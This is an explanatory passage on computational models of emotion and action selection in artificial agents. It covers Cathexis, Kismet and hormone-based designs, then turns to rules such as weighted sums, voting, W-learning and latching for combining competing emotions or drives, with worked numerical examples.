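The agent is now afraid, pleased and angry at once, with fear strongest by a small margin. That margin depends on the earlier bark. If the bark had left fear at 0.14, just under the threshold, fear would not have inhibited enjoyment or excited anger. The new intensities would have been 0.67 for fear, 0.70 for enjoyment and 0.30 for anger, making enjoyment the strongest.

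If the dog stays where it is and the elicitors don't change, the units continue to affect one another:

| Unit | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Enjoyment | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Anger | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fear starts with a small lead over enjoyment and ends up completely dominant, as Minsky expected of agencies that inhibit one another. Without excitation or inhibition, the fourth update would give 1.00 for fear, 0.88 for enjoyment and 0.56 for anger. Fear would still be strongest, but the agent would also be strongly attracted to the food. The agent's emotional state therefore depends about as much on the gains the designer chose as on the dog.

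The ceiling also causes fear and anger to tie at 1.00, although the situation contributes more than twice as much to fear as to anger. A program that acts on the strongest emotion would then need another way to choose between running away and attacking.

### Preventing runaway activation

Units that excite one another can keep each other active long after the event that triggered them. Minsky called this the avalanche effect. Velásquez notes that sadness can cause anger and anger can cause sadness, so a designer might well connect the two units in both directions.

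Suppose that each excites the other with a gain of 0.6, that decay again halves old intensities, and that both start at 0.2. At every update, each unit keeps half its own intensity and receives 0.6 times the other's, so both grow by 10%. After 17 updates, both reach the ceiling of 1 and stay there, even if nothing sad or annoying happens.

Cathexis can control this through Minsky's cross-exclusion or through negative feedback, in which a unit sends out an inhibitory signal proportional to its own intensity. Suppose something pleasant nearby holds the agent's enjoyment at 0.3, and enjoyment inhibits both anger and sadness with a gain of 0.1. This takes 0.03 off each at every update, which is enough to stop the buildup only if the inhibition starts early. If anger and sadness start at 0.2, both fall below the threshold after five updates and stop exciting each other. If they start at 0.4, they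 gain 0.04 and lose only 0.03, so they still climb to the ceiling.

Velásquez leaves the developer to set the gains that determine which emotions excite or inhibit which. He mentions as typical that fear inhibits happiness and that happiness and sadness inhibit each other, but he doesn't prescribe these relationships. He suggests that unusual gains might be used to model emotional disorders. This flexibility makes Cathexis hard to test as a theory of human emotion, because a developer could find gains to fit many patterns of behaviour. It would become testable if someone fixed the gains in advance and compared the predictions with people's reactions.

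### Mood and temperament

Cathexis treats a mood as low arousal in the same units that produce emotions, whereas EMA computes mood separately. Velásquez follows the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp in this. A strongly active unit tends to suppress competing units, but several units can be slightly active together, which allows for many different moods.

A mood makes the matching emotion easier to trigger because that emotion's unit starts closer to its threshold. Suppose a distant growl adds 0.12 to fear. In a calm agent, fear rises from zero to 0.12 and stays below the threshold of 0.15. In an anxious agent, an earlier fright has left fear at 0.08. That level halves to 0.04, and the same growl then raises it to 0.16, so the agent becomes afraid.

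An agent's thresholds determine its temperament. An agent with a fear threshold of 0.10 would react to the growl even when calm. From this one occasion, an observer could not tell which agent was in an anxious mood and which had a fearful temperament. The difference would show later, since the mood can pass while the threshold stays the same.

Velásquez argues that moods outlast emotions because low intensities decay more slowly, but that depends on the decay function. Under the halving rule in the examples, an intensity of 0.1 takes as many updates to halve as one of 0.8, so moods would disappear quickly. However, the main loop in the thesis runs a unit's decay function only while the unit is active. Taken literally, this would make a mood last until another emotion inhibited it or new events turned it into an emotion.

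### Simon the Toddler

Velásquez tried out Cathexis with Simon, a simulated toddler who appears on screen as a cartoon face. Simon has the six emotion units and four drives: hunger, thirst, fatigue and an interest in playing. The user can give him toys, food or spoiled milk, turn off the light, change the room temperature, or play a loud noise.

Each cycle starts with new events in Simon's surroundings. The program updates his drives, then his emotions, and then the value of every behaviour he could perform. A behaviour's value is the sum of whatever favours it, such as an emotion, a drive or an object in view, and the behaviour with the highest value takes control. Elliott (1997), in a survey of emotion models, called this winner-take-all rule "somewhat controversial in its pure form".

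The chosen behaviour can also change Simon's drives and emotions. When his sadness exceeds 1.66 (Velásquez did not limit intensities to 1 here), the "Sorrowful" behaviour becomes available. It displays a sad face, plays a crying sound, lowers his hunger and makes him more tired. These changes affect his emotions in the next cycle, so an emotion can influence others through behaviour as well as through direct excitation and inhibition.

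When Simon was hungry and had no food, his distress rose, and he became sad and angry. Once he had eaten, those emotions faded and he became happy. Darkness frightened him, and spoiled milk disgusted him. Users could adjust his thresholds and gains with on-screen controls, and different settings made him respond very differently to the same events.

Velásquez built Simon mainly to debug the model. He reports that the parts worked together as designed and that building the toddler was easier than expected. The thesis contains no measurements of Simon's behaviour, no ratings by observers, and no comparison with real children or with a version of Simon whose units didn't interact. Simon therefore shows that the equation can run a plausible character, but not that inhibition makes the character more convincing or better at meeting its needs. Elliott praised the effort to test the model in both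 Simon and a robot called Mutant, but thought it was too early to tell whether the model's checks and balances would work more generally.

### Kismet

Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, took a related approach with Kismet, a robot head with a movable face and neck that responded to people's movements and tone of voice. Kismet had three drives: for contact with people, for playing with toys and for rest. Both too much and too little stimulation reduced the robot's well-being, so it could be "lonely" but could also need to get away from someone who came too close.

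Kismet's emotions start with releasers, processes that combine what the robot perceives with its current needs. A toy at a comfortable distance activates the "desired toy" releaser if Kismet currently needs play, but the "undesired toy" releaser if it needs human company. If the toy comes too close and moves too fast, it activates the "threatening toy" releaser. Breazeal describes releasers as simple cognitive assessments, and they perform many of the functions that appraisal performs in EMA. A programmer has to write each releaser by hand.

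Kismet then tags every active releaser with values for arousal, valence and stance (readiness to approach or withdraw), each between −1250 and +1250. A threatening toy gets 1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence and −1000 for stance. Stance separates anger from fear. Both are unpleasant and highly aroused, but anger goes with approach and fear with withdrawal, so a robot that used only arousal and valence could easily confuse them.

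At first, Breazeal averaged the tags of all active releasers, but this failed in dangerous situations. If Kismet was tired and someone waved a toy in its face, the low arousal from fatigue cancelled out the high arousal from the threat. The robot ended up in a mildly unpleasant state and did nothing to protect itself. In the later version, each emotion has a filter that admits only the tags that fit it. Fear's filter keeps out the low arousal from fatigue, so it no longer cancels out the arousal from the threat. Likewise, if Kismet met the dog beside the food, the appeal of the food would not reduce its fear.

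Kismet has nine emotion processes: joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. Each has an activation level:

activation = elicitor strength + bias + persistence − decay

Elicitor strength measures how well the admitted tags fit the emotion, and it is zero if the arousal, valence or stance condition is missing. The bias makes some emotions easier to trigger than others. Persistence gives an active emotion an advantage so that the robot doesn't switch rapidly between emotions. Decay gradually removes that advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear has an elicitor strength of 0.5 and a persistence bonus of 0.2, while interest has an elicitor strength of 0.6. Fear starts at 0.7 and stays in control until decay has removed more than 0.1, when interest takes over.

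In Breazeal's model, the emotion with the highest activation wins. The formula contains no inhibition between emotions, so a losing emotion keeps its full activation and can take over as soon as the winner fades. In Cathexis, a suppressed emotion first has to build up again. Breazeal's filters also rule out many emotions before activations are compared. In her example of a threatening stimulus, only fear meets all three conditions, so no other emotion competes with it.

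Each emotion has a lower threshold for facial expression than for behaviour, so a winning emotion shows on Kismet's face before it changes what the robot does. A person who shakes a toy too close to the robot first sees a fearful face. If the person continues, the robot closes its eyes and turns away. The fearful face gives the person a chance to back off before the robot protects itself.

An emotion can also change while the situation stays the same. When Kismet fails to reach a goal, its frustration starts with a withdrawn stance. The stance shifts towards approach as the failure continues, which makes anger more likely. Kismet therefore becomes angry because it has been frustrated for long enough, whereas EMA's agent becomes angry when it gains control over the threat. Under Kismet's rule, a robot kept from its food by the dog could eventually attack the dog without having found any way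 to beat it.

### How Kismet differs from Cathexis

Breazeal names three differences between Kismet and Cathexis. Unlike Cathexis, Kismet represents information from perception, drives, behaviour and emotion in the same three numbers. Kismet also generates facial expressions from those numbers. Simon could show stored pictures for different emotions, but Kismet's face could blend nine basic postures and change continuously. Although only one emotion wins at a time, the face can show subtler states, such as a sly grin.

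Kismet's emotions also had less control over its behaviour than those of Velásquez's later robots. His robots had to avoid danger and find "food", and emotions triggered most of what they did. Kismet lived among friendly people and spent most of its time content or interested, so a separate behaviour system made most of its choices, and emotions were only one influence on that system. They mattered most when something went wrong, such as when the robot had too little company or too much. Competition between emotions therefore affects only a small part of what a robot with this design does.

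### What the tests of Kismet measured

Breazeal tested whether people could recognise Kismet's expressions. She showed pictures of seven expressions to 17 people, 12 of them children, and asked them to choose from ten labels. They picked the intended label 47% to 83% of the time, depending on the expression, compared with 10% for random guessing. Fear was the hardest to recognise. Seven people then watched video clips in which Kismet also moved its body, and chose from seven labels. They picked the intended label 57% to 86% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

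These results suggest that people can recognise the face's expressions, although the groups were small and choosing from a list of labels is easier than naming an expression freely. They provide no evidence about the competition between emotions, because an animator could have posed the same faces by hand.

In another study, five women, one of whom had often interacted with Kismet before, spoke to the robot in several languages. They tried to praise it, scold it, soothe it or get its attention, and signalled when they thought they had succeeded. All of them used the robot's expressions to judge whether it had understood. Several felt guilty after scolding it, and some apologised.

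The emotion system was running in this study, so the study shows that the whole robot could hold people's attention and influence how they spoke. But Breazeal did not compare Kismet with a version that lacked the competition between emotions. A robot that just lowered its head whenever it detected a scolding tone might have caused the same guilt. To find out what the competition contributes, researchers would need to have people interact with both versions, preferably in situations that trigger two emotions at once.

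### Abbott and simulated hormones

Emotions can also influence one another without direct connections. Working in Minsky's Society of Mind framework, Dolores Cañamero built Abbott, an artificial creature in a two-dimensional world. Abbott's emotions release simulated hormones, which change what it perceives and how strong its drives are. *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (Cañamero, 1997) describes the first stage of the project, in which Abbott resembles a newborn and acts mainly on bodily needs and basic emotions. A technical report, *A hormonal model of emotions for behavior control* (1997), is named after this hormonal approach.

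In the example of the dog and the food, fear could suppress enjoyment even with no connection between the two. The dog's approach triggers fear, which releases a hormone that halves the creature's sense of hunger and makes threats seem 50% greater. With the elicitors from the earlier example, the contribution to enjoyment drops from 0.45 to about 0.23, and the contribution to fear rises from 0.70 to 1.05.

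Hormones can simplify the design. Six units that can each affect the other five have 30 possible one-way connections, and the designer of Cathexis has to choose a gain for every connection in use. With hormones, the designer instead decides which hormones each emotion releases and how sensitive each drive or sense is to them. But a hormone affects everything sensitive to it. A fear hormone that dulls hunger may also dull it when the creature urgently needs to eat, so a creature that stays near the dog for too long could starve.

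Cañamero and her colleagues continued this line of work. In the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005), Orlando Avila-García and Cañamero discuss how hormones can modulate perception when an agent selects actions. *A Flexible Component-Based Robot Control Architecture for Hormonal Modulation of Behaviour*, by Hickton, Lewis and Cañamero, combines artificial hormones with separate software components in a design for research on how robots interact with people.

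Velásquez (2007) moved in a similar direction without using hormones. *When Robots Weep* describes a version of Cathexis rebuilt around "affect programs" and tested on physical and simulated robots, including a pet robot called Yuppy and a baby gorilla called Coco. An affect program makes coordinated changes to the robot's perception, attention, drives, learning and movement. When fear takes over, for example, it changes what the robot notices and learns as well as whether it runs.

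## How competing emotions are combined into one action

After one update beside the dog, the agent's fear is 0.70, its enjoyment is 0.60 and its anger is 0.40. To act, it needs a combination rule, which turns the preferences of several units into one action. In Kismet, the strongest emotion determined the action, while Simon the Toddler added up the influences favouring each behaviour. Designers can also use other rules, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the emotions.

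Suppose the agent can flee, approach the food or wait. Each unit scores every action for how well it suits that emotion, again with invented numbers:

| Unit | Intensity | Flee | Approach | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Enjoyment | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The anger unit gives its highest score to approaching, because the dog is standing in front of the food and going to the food also means confronting the dog. Every unit gives its second-highest score to waiting.

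### Five combination rules

| Rule | Input from each unit | Computation | Output here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | intensity and favourite action | take the favourite of the most intense unit | flee |
| Weighted sum | intensity and a score for every action | multiply scores by intensities and add them up for each action | wait (1.05, against 1.00 for approach and 0.70 for flee) |
| One vote per unit | favourite action | count the votes | approach, by 2 to 1 |
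| Ranked ballots | all actions in order of preference | give 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | approach (4 points, against 3 for wait and 2 for flee) |
| Veto | forbidden actions, plus the input for a second rule | remove the forbidden actions, then apply the second rule | wait, if fear forbids approach and a weighted sum decides the rest |

Winner-take-all needs little information and gives a clear answer quickly, but it ignores agreement between weaker emotions. Enjoyment and anger both favour approaching and have a combined intensity of 1.00, yet fear determines the action because its intensity of 0.70 is higher than either of theirs alone.

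The weighted sum does take that agreement into account. It also counts second choices, so waiting wins with a score of 0.70 × 0.7 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 1.05. The margin is small enough that if fear falls from 0.70 to 0.62, waiting scores 0.994 and the agent approaches instead. Winner-take-all would still make it flee, because fear is still the strongest emotion.

With these scores, the agent never flees under the weighted sum if enjoyment and anger stay the same. Even when fear is 1.00, fleeing scores 1.00 and waiting scores 1.26. To make a terrified agent run, a designer would have to lower fear's score for waiting or make fear's weight grow faster than its intensity.

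Giving each unit one vote ignores intensity, so two mild emotions can outvote terror. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the emotions. If the program had separate units for fear of the dog and fear of pain, and both favoured fleeing, the vote would be tied at 2 to 2.

The points system in the table is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Its ballots record that fear ranks waiting second but not that fear scores waiting almost as high as fleeing, and without that information waiting no longer wins.

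A veto can protect the agent from an action that would otherwise win enough support. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the drives of living things as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. Under such a constraint, no amount of food makes up for exceeding that budget. However, vetoes can cause deadlock. If each unit could forbid any action it scored 0, only waiting would remain, and if waiting were impossible, the agent would have no permitted action.

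A strong veto may also keep the agent hungry. In *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) studied agents that combine several value functions to explore safely, and found a trade-off between safety and efficiency. If fear blocks every approach to a dog, the agent will avoid bites but never learn that some dogs are harmless.

### DAMN: voting on where to steer

In the 1990s, the roboticist Julio Rosenblatt developed a well-known voting system for robots, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN). Its voters are behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, following a road and heading for a goal, rather than emotions. Each behaviour scores a fixed set of steering options, from hard left to hard right, between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly in favour). An arbiter multiplies these votes by a weight for each behaviour, adds them up, smooths the totals across neighbouring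 options and picks the highest. The behaviour weights take the place of emotional intensities in this weighted sum.

Averaging commands can produce an action that every behaviour opposes, and voting over options avoids this. Suppose a tree is straight ahead, and one behaviour recommends a hard left while another recommends a hard right. Averaging the two would steer straight into the tree. In DAMN, both behaviours would vote against going straight, so one of the turns would win.

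Mixing outputs on a face can also convey something other than the emotions being mixed. *Simplifying the Design of Human-Like Behaviour* (Bryson and Tanguy, 2010) describes an animated face that can show two emotions at once. In an experiment with 60 people, viewers read raised lip corners as a sign of happiness and a frown as a sign of anger, but read the two together as insincerity.

Negative votes make a large difference to the agent beside the dog. In the original scores, fear's score for approaching is 0, which neither supports the action nor counts against it. If that score is −1 instead, the total for approaching drops from 1.00 to 0.30. The agent then waits until fear falls below about 0.26 before it approaches, compared with about 0.63 under the original scores.

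### Learned scores and W-learning

In DAMN, a designer writes the rules that produce each behaviour's votes. In modular reinforcement learning, each module learns its scores from rewards. Each score is a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward the module will receive if the agent takes an action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent can add the modules' Q-values for each action and take the action with the highest total.

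Adding Q-values has a flaw, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars analysed in 2003. Standard Q-learning computes each module's values as if that module will control all later actions. In our example, waiting may get 0.7 from fear because the agent could still flee a moment later, and 0.6 from enjoyment because it could still approach. The sum includes the value of both fleeing and approaching, although the agent can do only one. If nothing changes, waiting gets the same total at the next step, so the agent keeps waiting. Russell and Zimdars proposed that each module instead learn its values from the actions the whole agent actually takes.

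Mark Humphrys took a different approach in W-learning, also in the 1990s. Each module proposes its best action and learns a second number, W, for how much it loses when another module gets its way. The module with the highest W controls the next action. After each step, every module that did not get its way updates its W:

Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α)Wᵢ(x) + α[Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y, b))]

Here x is the current state, aᵢ the action that module i proposed, rᵢ the reward it received and y the state that followed. The maximum is over the actions b available in y. The learning rate α sets how fast W changes, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. The square brackets contain the value the module predicted for its own proposal minus the value it received.

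For simplicity, suppose that each unit's Q-value is its score times its intensity and that every W starts at zero. Fear gets control by chance, and the agent flees. Over repeated encounters, enjoyment's W rises towards 0.60 and anger's towards 0.40, so enjoyment takes over and the agent approaches. Fear's loss is now 0.70, so its W eventually passes enjoyment's and the agent settles on fleeing. The agent never waits, because no unit proposes waiting.

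W-learning and winner-take-all choose the same action here, but they can differ. If the agent could reach the food while staying well away from the dog, fear's score for approaching might be 0.9. Fear's loss from approaching would then be only 0.07, while enjoyment's loss from fleeing would still be 0.60. W-learning would therefore choose to approach, whereas winner-take-all would still choose to flee because fear is the most intense emotion. W measures how much an emotion stands to lose in a particular disagreement, which is usually a better basis for giving it control than intensity alone.

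Later systems use neural networks to estimate both numbers. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies these "deep W-networks" to a web server, where one policy learns to reduce response time and another learns to reduce the cost of the server's configuration. The policy with the higher W picks the configuration. The W-networks start training after the policies, which makes learning more stable.

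### When the scales don't match

A designer who uses a weighted sum assumes that 0.70 of fear and 0.70 of enjoyment should count equally, but may have no good reason to believe this. If the anger unit ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the same anger in the same situation would have an intensity of 0.80. The total would then be 1.40 for approaching and 1.25 for waiting, so the agent would approach. An agent using winner-take-all would also approach, because anger would now be the most intense emotion.

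W-learning has the same problem, because each module measures its losses in its own rewards. Doubling a module's rewards doubles its W. Giving each unit one vote or using ranked ballots avoids the problem by discarding the numbers, but then mild unease counts as much as terror.

Putting every unit on a scale from 0 to 1 makes their values look comparable but does not ensure that they are. An agent's worst fear may be about losing its life, while its greatest enjoyment may be about a good meal. By giving both a maximum of 1, the designer treats them as equally important.

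Fixed weights can also fail when the stakes vary. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses an agent that gives each objective a fixed weight and chooses actions with a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher weighted totals more likely. When the stakes for one objective are large enough, the agent can become almost certain to take the action that is best for that objective, even in a situation where humans never reward that action.

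For example, suppose fear has a weight of 0.9 and gives fleeing a value of 1, while enjoyment has a weight of 0.1 and supports approaching food. If the food also has a value of 1, the agent approaches it about 31% of the time. If the food has a value of 100, the agent approaches it more than 99.9% of the time. Giving enjoyment a small weight does little to stop it from overriding fear unless the designer also limits how large the values can become.

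### Preference cycles and Arrow's theorem

Ranked ballots need no common scale, but they can produce a collective preference that goes round in a circle. Suppose the units had these preferences instead:

| Unit | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | flee | wait | approach |
| Enjoyment | approach | flee | wait |
| Anger | wait | approach | flee |

Enjoyment might rank fleeing above waiting because there is more food in the other direction. Anger might rank waiting first because waiting means standing one's ground. The units vote 2 to 1 for fleeing over waiting, waiting over approaching, and approaching over fleeing. An agent that keeps comparing its current action with one alternative could therefore keep switching indefinitely, even if its surroundings stay the same.

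The original scores produce no such cycle, since approaching beats each of the other actions by 2 to 1. As long as the intensities stay fixed, a weighted sum can't produce a cycle whatever the scores, because it gives each action a single number, and numbers have a consistent order.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble with rankings goes deeper than majority voting. His theorem covers rules that combine the rankings of two or more voters (but not infinitely many) over at least three options. It asks for five things:

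- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- Whether one option ranks above another in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always determine the result whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the fourth condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the original rankings, approaching gets 4 points and waiting 3. If the agent could also wait in the rain or in a puddle, and every unit ranked these two options directly below ordinary waiting, a first place would be worth 4 points and a second place 3. Approaching would then get 8 points and ordinary waiting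 9. Adding two options that no unit prefers to ordinary waiting would therefore change the agent's action from approaching to waiting.

Arrow's theorem applies if the emotion units submit only rankings. A weighted sum of comparable scores avoids it because it also uses the strength of each preference. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if voters submit numerical scores but their scales can't be compared. So using emotional intensities avoids the theorem only if the agent's designer has made the units' scales comparable.

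Majority voting also can't produce a cycle when there are only two options. With more options, it avoids cycles if the actions can be ordered along a line and each unit ranks actions lower the further they are from its favourite, at least when the number of units is odd. Fleeing, waiting and approaching can be ordered this way by distance from the dog. The original rankings fit this order, but the cyclic ones don't, because enjoyment ranks waiting, the middle option, last.

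The theorem also matters less for emotions than for elections, because an agent usually needs one action, not a complete ranking. The ban on dictators protects people's right to a say in decisions that affect them, and an emotion unit presumably has no such right. A designer could reasonably let fear override everything else when a car is coming towards the agent. The designer still has to prevent the agent from cycling between actions or changing its choice for irrelevant reasons.

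### Switching back and forth

Even a rule without cycles can make an agent switch actions too often. With the original scores, the agent waits if fear is above about 0.63 and approaches if it is lower. If fear moves between 0.62 and 0.64 because the dog keeps shifting its feet, the agent keeps starting towards the food and stopping. Winner-take-all has the same problem when two units have nearly the same intensity.

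A small bonus for the current action reduces switching back and forth, as persistence did in Kismet. Suppose the agent adds 0.02 to the total for whatever it is already doing. It then starts to approach only when fear falls below 0.60 and stops only when fear rises above about 0.66, so small changes between those values don't alter its action. A larger bonus would widen the gap but delay the agent's response if the dog became more dangerous.

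In *Affective Action Selection and Behavior Arbitration for Autonomous Robots*, Scheutz makes persistence a separate state. In his simplest example, a robot can forage or play, and hunger triggers the comparison between the two. Whenever the robot switches, persistence jumps to a high value and then slowly fades. The robot keeps playing until hunger exceeds persistence, even if foraging already has the higher activation.

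Scheutz also built a robot that could explore an office, look for soda cans and play hide-and-seek. It reconsidered its activity when, for example, its frustration exceeded its persistence, so repeated failure made it more likely to switch activities. In a new room, people found it hard to interrupt the robot's exploration and get it to play. Scheutz had run only a few unsystematic trials, which show that the mechanism can work but not how much it improves the robot's performance. He cautions that the robot's "frustration" and similar states are not the same as the human states with those names.

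Some designs give the winner control for a fixed period. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), separate policies bid for control, and the winning policy keeps it for a set number of steps. This prevents rapid switching, but if the period is long, the agent may need a way to interrupt it in an emergency.

### Lasting emotional states

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson argues that preventing this kind of switching is one of the main functions of emotions. *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) compares three timescales in animals. Electrical signals between nerve cells can change behaviour within tens of milliseconds, and learning can last a lifetime. Hormones and other chemical signals act over minutes or longer, about as long as it takes to finish a meal or escape from a predator. Bryson argues that chemical control has survived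 in animals with complex brains because it works on this intermediate timescale.

Her basic remedy is a latch, which has a high threshold for starting an activity and a lower one for stopping. An agent might start eating when its hunger reaches 0.8 and continue until it drops to 0.2. With a single threshold of 0.8, one bite would end the meal, and a moment later the agent would be hungry enough to start again. A latch can also work for emotions such as fear, which rises quickly and fades slowly, whereas hunger builds slowly and falls quickly once the agent eats.

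A strict latch can waste time if something interrupts the activity. In Bryson's simulations of monkeys, an animal that had almost finished grooming might lose its partner, spend five minutes pursuing another one, and then need only five more seconds of grooming. Her solution, flexible latching, makes the agent reconsider its goals after such an interruption.

Bryson and Philipp Rohlfshagen tested flexible latching on simulated agents that had to eat and drink but also had less urgent goals, grooming and exploring. They measured how much time each agent had left for the less urgent goals while keeping itself alive. Agents with latches always did better than agents without them. Interruptions made strict latches much less efficient, and flexible latching recovered much of the loss. The competing goals were needs rather than emotions, so the experiment is better evidence for persistence in general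 than for any particular model of fear or anger.

Bryson originally stored drives inside separate behaviour modules and scheduled important activities by how often the agent should attend to them. She came to think this was a mistake, and that a small network of competing states should choose the agent's main goal. She doesn't recommend such networks for every detail of behaviour, because they scale badly with the number of possible actions. In our example, fear and enjoyment could compete over whether to escape or eat, and an ordinary plan could then handle each step of the escape.

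Lasting emotional states can also change the outcome without changing the combination rule. Bryson and Tanguy sent their animated face three happiness signals followed by three anger signals, and repeated this series with the face in different moods. In a negative mood, the face responded angrily to all three anger signals. In a neutral mood, it responded to the first and third, because leftover happiness dampened the second. In a positive mood, it showed no anger.

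### Learning the weights

Designers can let an agent learn how much weight to give each unit. The survey *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024) describes one method that learns a separate "decision value" for weighting the Q-values of different objectives. An agent could learn this way to give fear more weight near large dogs than near small ones.

The weights can also come from the agent's current needs. *Reward Bases*, by Millidge, Song and colleagues, proposes that animals learn separate values for rewards such as food and water, and weight each value by how much they need that reward. Suppose a lake has a water value of 0.9 and a bush has a food value of 0.8. If thirst is 0.2 and hunger is 0.9, the lake scores 0.18 and the bush 0.72. If the needs are reversed, the lake scores 0.81 and the bush 0.16. The animal can therefore change its preference immediately, without relearning the values.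 The weighted sum above uses emotional intensities as weights in the same way.

Learning the weights requires a measure of the whole agent's success. If the designer rewards the agent only for food, it may learn to ignore fear, and if the designer punishes every bite very heavily, it may learn to starve. The designer therefore still decides how much safety matters, but by setting the reward instead of the weights. *Alignment by Socialization* identifies another drawback. If an agent starts by giving some weight to every objective and then learns which ones its environment rewards, it does less well because it keeps some weight on objectives that never earn a reward.

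### One learner or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares an agent that has a separate learner for each bodily need with an agent that has a single learner for all of them. The separate learners represent drives, not emotions, and each learns to keep one internal variable, such as blood sugar or water, near its target. But like competing emotions, they share one body, and the agent adds up their preferences to choose an action.

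The agents lived in a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area. An agent could see the resources in the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and move in four directions. It started in the centre with all four internal levels at 0.5 and had to raise them to 5 and keep them there. Every level fell by 0.004 per step. Staying in one place could satisfy one need, but the other three would get worse. Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

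The single-learner agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. Its reward at each step was the reduction in overall need, calculated by raising each of the four deviations from target to the fourth power, adding the results, and taking the square root of the sum. The modular agent had four smaller deep Q-networks. Each received the same input as the single network but a reward based on only one need. The agent added their Q-values for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

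Dulberg and colleagues first confirmed that the single learner reliably reached the targets. They then tuned its discount factor and used the best setting, 0.5, for both agents. This makes the comparison fairer than one with a carelessly chosen baseline.

The largest difference was in exploration. Learning agents often begin with random moves so that they don't settle too early on a poor strategy. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 1% over periods ranging from one step to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with all of them. Even with the one-step period, the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners.

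They suggest that each module's choices help the others explore. When thirst directs the agent to water, the hunger module learns about a part of the grid it would not have chosen to visit. Similarly, an agent whose enjoyment occasionally overrules its fear could learn which dogs are harmless, although it would also risk a bite.

The modular agent also learned faster. When exploration decreased over 5,000 steps, it reached stable internal levels before the single learner, which initially overshot its targets. Dulberg and colleagues then tested the robustness of 50 trained copies of each agent by fixing one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the run, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the single learner did not clearly recover.

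The reward formula may explain part of that last result. A level fixed at 20 is 15 above its target, and 15 to the fourth power is 50,625. This large constant stays under the square root and shrinks the reward for every other improvement. If the other three levels are each 1 away from their targets and the single learner corrects one of them, its reward is about 0.32 when the fourth level is on target, but only about 0.002 when the fourth level is fixed at 20. The corresponding module in the modular agent receives a reward of 1 in both cases.

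So the single learner lost most of its incentive to look after the other needs. Combining needs into one reward risks this, but the risk depends on the formula. If the single learner's reward had come from a plain sum of squared deviations, the fixed level would have cancelled out. Testing a single learner with that reward would help show how much of the modular agent's robustness came from having separate learners.

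The discount factor of 0.5 also limits what the experiment can show about planning, because a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. With such a short horizon, the modules are less likely to suffer from the problem Russell and Zimdars found, since each module's assumptions about future control matter little. Dulberg and colleagues treat the simple sum as a starting point and suggest that another learning agent could adjust the drives' weights.

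The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to more varied environments. It again found that modular agents explored without a special mechanism and coped well with changing environments. They also still maintained their internal levels well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The paper attributed the last two advantages to the agents' exploration and to more efficient representations of what they had learned.

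Later researchers have mostly cited these results without repeating the experiments. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, praises the efficiency of the modular design. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites both versions as evidence against reducing an agent's goals to a single reward. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) used a single learner to manage two resources as well as fatigue and sleep. Their agent learned to keep its internal state in balance while moving through a continuous space, so an agent with competing needs doesn't always require a separate learner for each.

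## Where voting architectures and appraisal theories agree and conflict

A combination rule does the same arithmetic whether its inputs stand for fear and anger or for hunger and thirst, so it doesn't specify what the competing units are. Researchers hold three views on this. On the two-stage view, appraisal sets the strength of each emotion, and the emotions then compete over what the agent does. On the pattern view, an emotion is a coordinated change across the whole agent, so there is no separate fear unit that could vote. On the goal view, goals compete, and people afterwards call the competition "fear" or "anger".

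### The two-stage view

Lazarus and Roseman come close to the two-stage view. Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, explains that in theories like theirs, the agent combines its appraisals into one overall judgement, such as "danger". That judgement triggers fear, which brings a tendency to flee, a rush of adrenaline and a fearful face. Appraisals also trigger the basic emotions in one version of Ekman's theory. Velásquez put both stages into a program when he fed Roseman's appraisals into the emotion units of Cathexis. These theories all allow one situation to trigger several action tendencies, which blend if they are compatible and compete if they aren't.

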